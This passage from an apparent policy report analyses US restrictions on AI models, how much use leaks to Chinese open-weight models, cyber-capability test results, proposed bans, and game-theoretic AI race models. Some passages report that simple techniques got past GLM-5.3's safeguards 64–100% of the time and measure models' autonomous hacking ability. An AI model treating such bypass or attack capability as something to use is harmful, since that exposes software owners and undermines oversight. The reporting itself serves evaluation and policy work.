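A restriction improves security if it prevents more harm than leakage causes. Let *H* be the harm that dangerous users would do in a year with the restricted model, and *s* the share of that harm they could still do with the best foreign model. The restriction then prevents H × (1 − s). Let *N* be the number of customers who leave the restricted model, *L* the leakage rate, and *c* the average harm to security when one customer moves to a foreign model. Leakage then causes N × L × c.

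Suppose that *H* is 100 units, 1,000 customers leave and each move to a foreign model costs 0.05 units. These numbers are invented.

| Share of the harm still possible with a foreign model | Harm prevented | Net benefit at 10% leakage | Net benefit at 80% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | +65 | +30 |
| 60% | 40 | +35 | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | +15 | −20 |
| 100% | 0 | −5 | −40 |

If foreign models are much worse at the task the government is worried about, a restriction is worthwhile even when 80% of the domestic use it eliminates moves to them. If they are equally good at it, the restriction makes things worse even when only a small share moves.

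The harm to national security from each move, *c*, depends on how customers use the foreign model. It is probably small for a company that runs tested weights on its own servers, and larger for a defence supplier whose staff type into a Chinese app. A rule that mainly sends customers to Chinese weights on American clouds could therefore still benefit national security overall, even with a very high leakage rate.

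A restriction also gains less if defenders lose the model. If they would have used it to prevent 50 units of harm, a rule that withholds it from everyone gains only half as much. In the first row the rule would prevent 35 units, and with 80% leakage it would no longer be worthwhile. A rule that lets defenders keep the model avoids most of this loss. Anthropic did this voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

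The dispute over the June order was largely about *s*. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could already do what the bypass exposed, *s* was close to 100% and the order prevented almost nothing. If the bypass could have unlocked the underlying model's full ability, *s* was much lower.

### How far behind are Chinese models at hacking?

In July 2026 the gap between Chinese and American models was small in many subjects and large in hacking. These are some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three US models, as percentages:

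| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models, so the true gap in mathematics may be wider. But customers with ordinary work could lose little by switching, while a hacker cut off from the best US model would lose a great deal. In that case, a rule can cause high leakage to foreign models and still have a large benefit.

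Kimi K3 narrowed the gap later that month. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested the model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious result. The best US models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

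The two institutes also gave the models initial access to a simulated company network and asked them to carry out a 32-step attack on it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest US models finished it in six and seven of ten.

A hacker can try more than once, however. If Kimi K3 succeeds one time in ten, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the strongest US models. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost roughly $300 at Moonshot's list price if nearly all of them were input. That would be cheap for a criminal. But the one-in-ten estimate is shaky. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company.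 The institutes had switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so a hacker using the public versions would get less from them.

GLM-5.3 came closer still. In August, Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it improved the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if open Chinese models look dangerous, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Irregular was more reserved,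 finding that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once but still trailed the leading models.

The House committees concluded from the Anthropic result that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Other estimates differ. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3's lag at an estimated six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests.

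The lag limits how long a restriction can be useful. In an invented example, a rule prevents 10 units of harm a month until a foreign model catches up, and leakage causes 4 units a month for as long as the rule lasts. A one-month delay has a net benefit of 6 units. A one-year ban causes 48 units of harm through leakage. If foreign models take six months to catch up, the ban prevents 60 units, a net benefit of 12. If they take four months, it prevents only 40, a net loss of 8. In this example, the ban is harmful if the lag is at the bottom of the published range and worthwhile if it is at the top.

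## Would barring foreign models at home prevent the shift?

A government that fears its own restrictions will send users to Chinese models could bar those models too. The Trump administration considered this in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, but by early December it had not imposed a general ban. A ban would probably stop many American companies from using Chinese models hosted on cloud services. Officials would struggle to enforce it against downloaded copies, and it would not apply to customers in other countries.

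### The debate after Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 and evading American chip controls. Moonshot denied distilling other companies' models. Fable had been on sale for only about 18 days in total by then. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, thought the model "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher."

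Officials considered several responses, according to that article and *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026):

| Measure | How it would work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to export to a listed company | Z.ai (Zhipu) was already on the list; no new listings over distillation by mid-October |
| Emergency powers | The president declares an emergency and restricts dealings in Chinese models | Not used |
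| Procurement ban | Agencies may not buy or use Chinese models | Bills before Congress |
| Official warnings | Intelligence agencies and financial regulators write to companies | Joint advisory on distillation in September |
| Disclosure | Companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

The Entity List is poorly suited to barring foreign models because it controls what Americans supply to a company, not what they download from it. Z.ai's listing didn't stop Americans from using its models. Its GLM 5.3 Flash was one of the three most used models on OpenRouter in early October, and the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf had already incorporated Z.ai's models.

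Emergency powers are broader, but the law that grants them doesn't let the president block imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked orders against TikTok. It is unclear whether the exception would cover model weights.

Start-ups were the first to object. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reported that almost 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 22 July. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm, wrote for the Atlantic Council that the group cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. The group said losing access to foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence."

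Larger companies published their own letter two days later. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas." They did not mention China, and they conceded that once a developer publishes weights, "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse." Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

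Many signatories had a direct interest in the outcome. Fireworks AI sells access to Kimi K3, DoorDash uses Chinese models, and Nvidia makes the chips that run them. OpenAI also signed, but its position was less clear. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had favoured official guidance that would make Chinese open models legally riskier to use.

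Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He argued that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses," and would not stop China's armed forces from using a model trained in secret. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's suggestion that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years to deploy.

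Critics doubted that Anthropic was as neutral as it sounded. The Just Security article argued that Washington could use unproven claims of distillation to shut out Chinese models one by one, removing Anthropic's main open rivals. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

CEPA judged that opponents of a ban seemed to be winning by August. Lutnick was reportedly looking for ways to encourage American labs to release open models. In November the administration was still looking for ways to discourage use of Chinese AI without angering industry or Beijing.

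### Dependence and the Huawei precedent

The main argument for acting early is that dependence grows and becomes expensive to undo. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote in a joint report that what "begins as cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on." They compared Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

That equipment took a long time to remove. The congressional warning came in 2012, but regulators did not bar carriers from spending federal subsidies on it until 2019. Congress provided $1.9 billion for its removal in 2020, far less than the roughly $5 billion needed, and authorised the rest only in December 2024, twelve years after the warning.

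The committees also cite the Chinese drone maker DJI. By the time the government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models in December 2025, police forces, farmers and power companies already relied on DJI's products.

Both cases suggest that an early ban would have cost less to carry out than a late one. But the $5 billion is only the cost of removal. Rural carriers saved money on the equipment for years, and an early ban would have left some of their customers with more expensive or slower service.

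AI models are easier to replace than phone masts but harder to find, because a company may not know that a tool it bought contains a Chinese model.

### Higher costs and the electric-car precedent

A ban would raise costs for companies that chose Chinese models for their price. If a Chinese model costs 60% to 90% less than a leading American one, the same work would cost 2.5 to 10 times as much on the American model. The increase would be much smaller for companies that could use a cheap American model, such as Grok 4.5.

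A ban would also remove an alternative for people who had already lost an American model. In the invented market of 100 users, withdrawing one American model left 50 users on other American models, 33 on Chinese models and 17 without AI. If the government also barred Chinese models and enforced the ban perfectly, 25 of the 33 would switch to American models and about eight would stop using AI. That would leave 75 users on American models and 25 without AI.

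Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban with the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which are high enough to keep nearly all of them out. Brookings argues that the tariffs raised prices, reduced choice and innovation at home, and sped up Chinese dominance abroad.

The first two effects are easy to believe, since the tariffs removed cheap competitors. The claim about innovation is harder to test, because the United States also ended its tax credit for electric-car buyers in 2025. The claim about other countries is the weakest, because Chinese carmakers had a huge home market and low costs, and would probably have grown abroad whatever Washington did. The tariffs did keep Chinese cars off American roads, and supporters of a model ban want the same result for foreign models. But a model ban would be harder to enforce, because customs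 officers can't stop a file at a port the way they can stop a car.

Brookings also warns of retaliation. China can do little to retaliate against American AI services, since the leading American developers don't officially sell there. But it could respond in other areas, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

### What officials could check

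How well a ban worked would depend on how companies got the model.

| How a company uses the model | What officials could check | How a company could evade the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer's own service | Payments, app stores and internet traffic | A VPN or a foreign reseller |
| An American cloud provider | The provider's catalogue and customer records | A foreign cloud provider |
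| A downloaded file on its own servers | The company's own systems, usually after a tip-off | Keeping quiet |
| A renamed derivative | The seller's records, or a technical comparison with the suspected original | Not disclosing the original; the customer may not know |

A ban would be easiest to enforce on cloud providers, because there are few of them and they advertise what they sell. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department argued in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign information technology to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. The department used those powers against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars in 2025.

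Kimi K3's licence would make large hosts easier to identify. A business that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

The former official, who favours restrictions, concedes that downloaded files are much harder to control. Large companies would probably still obey a ban because they have auditors and lawyers and fear penalties, but criminals would not.

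A ban would also have to settle whether models derived from Chinese ones count as Chinese. Zhou describes a Senate proposal for the Defense Department, section 1651 of the annual defence bill, that covers any model "substantially derived" from a restricted one, including models that have been trained further, merged, distilled or compressed.

Under that definition, a file published by an American chipmaker could count as a Chinese model. Hugging Face used one such file, a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, to investigate its break-in in July, according to Brookings. An American model trained partly on a Chinese model's answers might also count, depending on how officials interpreted "substantially".

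Investigators who have the weights of two models can often tell if one was made by training the other further, because most of the weights barely change. Distillation doesn't copy any weights, so investigators would have to look for similarities in the models' answers, which are much weaker evidence.

### Customers in other countries

A ban at home does not change which models foreign customers can use. Suppose an American restriction drives 100 American and 100 foreign customers away from a model, and 30 in each group move to Chinese models, for a leakage rate of 30%. A perfectly enforced home ban would cut the rate to 15%, and a ban that missed a third of the American switchers would cut it to 20%.

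The June order against Anthropic is a more extreme case. If the company had been able to check nationality, nearly everyone who lost Fable would have been foreign. A ban on Chinese models in the United States would have done almost nothing to keep those customers.

Huawei's experience fits this pattern. It remained the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment after the United States shut it out.

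A ban could even weaken American companies abroad, since their foreign competitors could still build products on cheap Chinese models. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that American security researchers would no longer be able to examine models that everyone else was using. Lawmakers could avoid that problem by exempting security research, as one of the bills before Congress already does.

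### Narrower measures

Other proposals would act on different parts of the argument that restrictions help foreign models.

| Measure | What it would change | Effect outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The same safety tests for every model | The extra burden on American models, and the harm from unsafe foreign ones | Buyers anywhere could use published results |
| Disclosure | Where users go, and the harm from hidden Chinese models | Little |
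| Limits in government and critical infrastructure | The harm from switching, where it is likely to be greatest | Little |
| Limits on chips and distillation | The quality of future Chinese models, and so where users go | Affects Chinese models everywhere |
| Support for American open models | Where users go | Gives foreign customers an American alternative |

The administration's voluntary review covers only closed models, according to CEPA, so it burdens American companies but not Chinese open-weight developers. Testing every capable model would remove that difference in the American market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban* proposes allowing Chinese models on the market only if they pass such tests. China would have little basis to object in principle, since it already screens AI services before their public release.

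The former State Department official estimates that regular government testing would cost $60 million a year. The official expects that no current Chinese model would come close to passing, though CAISI found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. Whether a model passed would depend on which tests officials chose. A model that failed would be kept off American clouds but would still be available online.

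Reuters reported in November (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026) that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The former official doubts that labels would mean anything without public test results.

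Companies can disclose only what they know, so the House committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known what Composer 2 was built on.

The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Section 1651 would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would apply to the whole federal government and also cover software built on Chinese models. Neither had become law by mid-October.

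These limits are easier to enforce than a general ban, because the government can demand proof from suppliers before it pays them. Zhou writes that they may also lead companies serving federal agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries to rely less on Chinese models. The former official, by contrast, worries that code written with a Chinese model for a start-up could later end up in a defence contractor's systems.

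**Limits on chips and distillation.** On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Anthropic has also made distillation harder, and says its measures cut the reasoning text that others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. Such steps could make future Chinese models less attractive everywhere, but they don't affect models people have already downloaded.

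The House chairmen asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to have agencies use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

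American companies already release open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The start-up Reflection AI released its first, Beam, in October. But the best American open model ranked only tenth on the list the House committees consulted.

American developers may not need to match Kimi K3 to win customers back, because the most heavily used Chinese models are light and cheap. Beam has 501 billion parameters to K3's 2.8 trillion and uses only 23 billion for each query, which should keep its running costs down. Paying for such models is the harder problem, because anyone can download them free. Nvidia, which has invested about $800 million in Reflection, can recover the money through chip sales, but a company that sells only models can't.

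This is the only measure in the table that would give customers at home and abroad an American model they could keep. It also conflicts with the purpose of some restrictions, because criminals could also download an American open model that became as good at hacking as the models the government wants to hold back.

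## How do other governments respond to one country's restrictions?

How many users a unilateral restriction pushes to foreign models depends partly on how other governments respond. Users who leave a restricted American model can move to a Chinese one only while Beijing allows it. If China limited its own models as tightly, fewer users would switch to them.

### The race as a game

Opponents of regulation often describe AI as a race in which the country that slows down loses. A simple game shows when that is true. Two identical countries each choose strict or loose rules. If only one chooses loose rules, it wins users worth 4 units from the other. Loose rules in either country also let dangerous models out, which harms both because hackers and engineered viruses cross borders. If both choose strict rules, each scores zero. The table gives one country's score for three invented levels of harm.

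| Harm to each country | Both strict | Loose alone | Strict alone | Both loose | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if one is loose, 3 if both are | 0 | +3 | −5 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 if one is loose, 6 if both are | 0 | −1 | −9 | −6 | Coordination problem |
| 5 if one is loose, 10 if both are | 0 | −1 | −9 | −10 | Strict rules always best |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better with loose rules, whatever its rival does. Loose rules score 3 instead of 0 against a strict rival, and −3 instead of −5 against a loose one. Both countries therefore choose loose rules and get −3, although each would get 0 if both were strict. A promise to be strict doesn't help on its own, because each country gains by breaking it.

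In the coordination problem, each country does best by matching the other. If both are strict, neither wants to change, so the obstacle to both being strict is doubt about what the rival will do. With these payoffs, countries face this problem only if one loose country causes more than half the harm that two would cause. This is plausible for open-weight models with dangerous abilities, since one release reaches criminals everywhere.

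The number of users at stake matters as much as the harm. If a country gained only half a unit of users from loose rules, strict rules would be the better choice in all three cases. When a rule pushes few users to foreign models, neither country has much reason to race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters think and that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

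### Two models of races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

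Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. If the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* with *n* teams, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if this is above 1.

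The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any abilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in most versions extra teams make it more dangerous. More information about the teams' abilities also raises the risk, because when everyone's ability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. On this reasoning, the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models makes the race more dangerous.

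The model allows only one decision and one winner, but real developers release AI models every few months and watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies respond to each other over time, and notes that the players could also be states such as the United States and China. Both companies advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and the risk of one depends only on how advanced the leader is.

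If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the risk of disaster reaches a certain level. For example, if another year of development would raise a company's profits by 10% while its rival stood still, the companies may continue when the yearly risk is around 4%, but neither will continue once it passes 10%.

That limit can disappear when companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops then loses ground before its rival notices, so both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Distrust can have the same effect, because neither company stops if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic that will never stop. When trust is high, two rational companies almost never race forever. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other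 to stop first.

In the 2013 model, knowing how capable a rival is makes the race more dangerous, but in the 2026 model, learning quickly that a rival has stopped mostly makes it safer. An agreement between governments would therefore gain more from checking whether each side has stopped than from ranking their AI models.

People in a laboratory game also reacted to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Their unsafe choices reflected their own appetite for risk, their fear of falling behind and their opponent's behaviour. Governments have more advisers and more at stake, so the result only suggests how they might respond.

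### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri accepts national security as the goal but argues that racing to drop AI safety rules undermines it. In his view, when either country deregulates, both become less secure, because AI capabilities spread within months and a country's enemies can soon use whatever it releases without safeguards. He expects more hacking and disinformation in the near term, then small groups using models to make biological weapons, and eventually a rush to deploy systems that nobody can control. He thinks the argument for racing persists because companies want less oversight and politicians want a simple story.

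Supporters of deregulation can accept most of this and still argue that one country can't escape the race by itself, since everyone in a prisoner's dilemma can agree that two strict countries would do better than two loose ones. Anthropic's Amodei said in January 2026 that he would prefer a slowdown by all developers but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to a report that Fudenberg and Koh quote.

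Abiri's point about fast diffusion also supports his opponents' case. If Chinese models catch up within months, a limit on American models protects people only until then. This fits Commey's argument that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a substitute.

Abiri's argument is stronger for safeguards that work whichever model an attacker uses than for a licence that only American models need. One of his examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that checks its orders can catch a would-be weapon maker whether the help came from a Chinese or an American model. Such a rule costs AI developers almost nothing and gives users no reason to switch models.

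### China's rules at home and abroad

China is hard to classify as either strict or loose. It closely controls what AI services tell its own public, while its companies publish powerful models for the rest of the world. Even at home, The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* explains, the final 2023 rules required a company's AI output to comply with information controls only if the general public could see it.

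Some of Beijing's reasons for supporting open weights come from American chip controls. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and helps Chinese chipmakers tune their products to those models. It also lets Chinese banks and armed forces run models offline, without a supplier that could cut them off.

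Influence is another motive. In July, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which promises to help developing countries with AI. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries adopting free Chinese models will also accept the technical standards that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Companies have commercial reasons too. A product director at Z.ai said the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

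Chinese cities are also competing to reward AI developers, according to Lawfare. Beijing, for example, offers vouchers for computing time. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that government support for open weights may not continue.

### Tighter licences and export rules

Chinese developers are already attaching stricter conditions to the use of their weights. According to Willison's (2026) comparison of Moonshot's licences, the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required a business to display the model's name if its product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The Kimi K3 licence goes further by requiring a separate agreement with hosting companies that earn more than $20 million a year.

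Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that almost every cloud company that resells models is above that threshold. A company that runs K3 only for its own use doesn't need the agreement. Cloud customers will probably pay part of what Moonshot charges the host, which would narrow the price gap with American models.

The Chinese government may add its own limits. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (July 2026), officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. Two people familiar with the talks said the limits might apply only to future models.

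China's commerce ministry published draft export rules for 23 AI technologies on 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict companies from deploying models that contain controlled technology on servers abroad. It exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, as well as technology that is already public. The ministry promised simpler licences for open-source exports and said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Exporters had to register certain transfers from 16 October, and public consultation ran until 15 November.

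Those exemptions make the draft nearly the opposite of the June order against Anthropic, which stopped foreigners from using a hosted service. China would not restrict its hosted services but would control the transfer of models to foreign servers, where Airbnb runs Qwen. If Beijing applied such a rule strictly, American companies could use future Chinese models only through services that send their data to China, and would lose the safer option of running them on servers elsewhere. Many would probably choose an American model instead.

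So far Beijing has not applied its export controls strictly. An account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the same day that the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, were available for download.

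Even a strict final rule would probably not reverse the shift to Chinese models. Nobody can recall weights that are already released, and the most heavily used Chinese models are light and cheap, so Chinese officials have little security reason to hold them back. Customers who need the best open model would lose more. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advises users to stop assuming that every future Chinese release will be open to them.

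Shortages may limit the supply of Chinese models sooner than Chinese law does. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reported in November that American limits on chips and distillation could push GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 into 2027. Moonshot estimated that the time between its major releases could double.

China's response fits poorly with the simplest version of the race argument, in which a rival keeps its rules loose when the United States tightens its own. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes the limits under discussion in July as mirroring the American controls on Anthropic. But the June order can't be the only cause, because a legal scholar had already proposed filing requirements for basic models, security reviews for advanced ones and no open release for the most sensitive at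 a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May.

Chinese officials also had reasons unrelated to domestic safety. According to Reuters, they feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China, and they wanted to keep Chinese technology from leaving the country. Those concerns might lead China to restrict its models whether or not the United States restricted its own.

### Sovereign AI

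Countries without a leading AI developer have to decide whose restrictions to accept. Many want "sovereign AI", meaning AI they can run under their own control. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that most countries can afford parts of that goal, such as controlling where a model runs and who holds the data, but that few can afford to train models as good as the leaders'.

The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a government matched the leaders' budget today and then kept its spending flat, its budget would be between an eighth and a forty-third of theirs after three years. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for leading models, but even China is far behind on spending. Cheung and Wang cite 2025 figures that put AI investment by the four biggest American technology firms at $350 billion or more, and by their Chinese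 rivals at less than $40 billion.

Running someone else's open-weight model is far cheaper than building one. Kimi K3 is too demanding for a small hospital to run, but a national data centre could run it. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. A downloaded model is useful protection for an ally worried about another sudden withdrawal, though Beijing may restrict later versions and Washington may object to its use.

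*Sovereign by necessity?* therefore recommends other measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, computing shared between neighbouring countries and better basic security. Better security is probably the best value, since most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failures such as unpatched software. Guarantees could also help the United States, because an ally with a firm promise of notice before a cut-off would have less reason to install a Chinese backup.

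### How one country's rule spreads

A rule can stop being unilateral if companies or governments elsewhere adopt it. For example, when regulators in a large market set a strict standard, foreign companies must meet it to sell there, and they may apply it everywhere because keeping two versions costs more. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence on products sold around the world.

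For AI, the effect probably depends on what a rule covers. A company can easily withhold a feature from one region, as OpenAI did when it launched Advanced Voice Mode in Britain but not in the EU, so rules on individual features stay local. A requirement to test a model before release should spread further, because the company sells the same model everywhere and has to run the tests only once. But a developer that doesn't need European customers, or whose model weights they can download anyway, has little reason to comply.

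Governments can also copy each other's export controls. According to the newsletter AI Central, after the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, it negotiated parallel controls with Japan and the Netherlands. Those countries were the right partners because their companies make much of the machinery needed to produce advanced chips. The agreement came late, but it closed off suppliers that American rules alone could not easily have stopped from selling to China.

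In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers for chip exports and required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, two days before it was due to take effect, according to Cheung and Wang. The rule imposed a system on other countries instead of asking them to adopt their own, so nothing remained after the US rescinded it. The rule also exempted published weights, and Chinese legal scholars concluded that a model posted on a site such as Hugging Face could spread worldwide without an American licence.

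Shared testing requires less of governments. British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026, which gave buyers in both countries the same evidence without obliging Moonshot to change anything. If more governments accepted the same tests, a developer could satisfy several governments at once, and a country that required the tests would disadvantage its own companies less.

### Agreements between the United States and China

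The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. None of these measures limits what a company may build or release. In *A Shifting AI Policy Landscape*, the law firm Baker McKenzie finds it hard to imagine the two countries agreeing on where to set such limits, partly because American intelligence agencies regard China as a persistent hacking threat.

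Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July conference in Shanghai, found that export controls and trade blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. Chinese participants most often asked for companies to be removed from the blacklists, a concession Washington could offer.

Rules on publication would be the easiest to monitor. If both countries agreed not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability, anyone could see a breach, because the model would be online. EconoTimes reports that China's October draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code, which is already a step in that direction. It would be harder for either government to check what the other was training in secret, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, learning late what the other side is doing can keep both sides racing.
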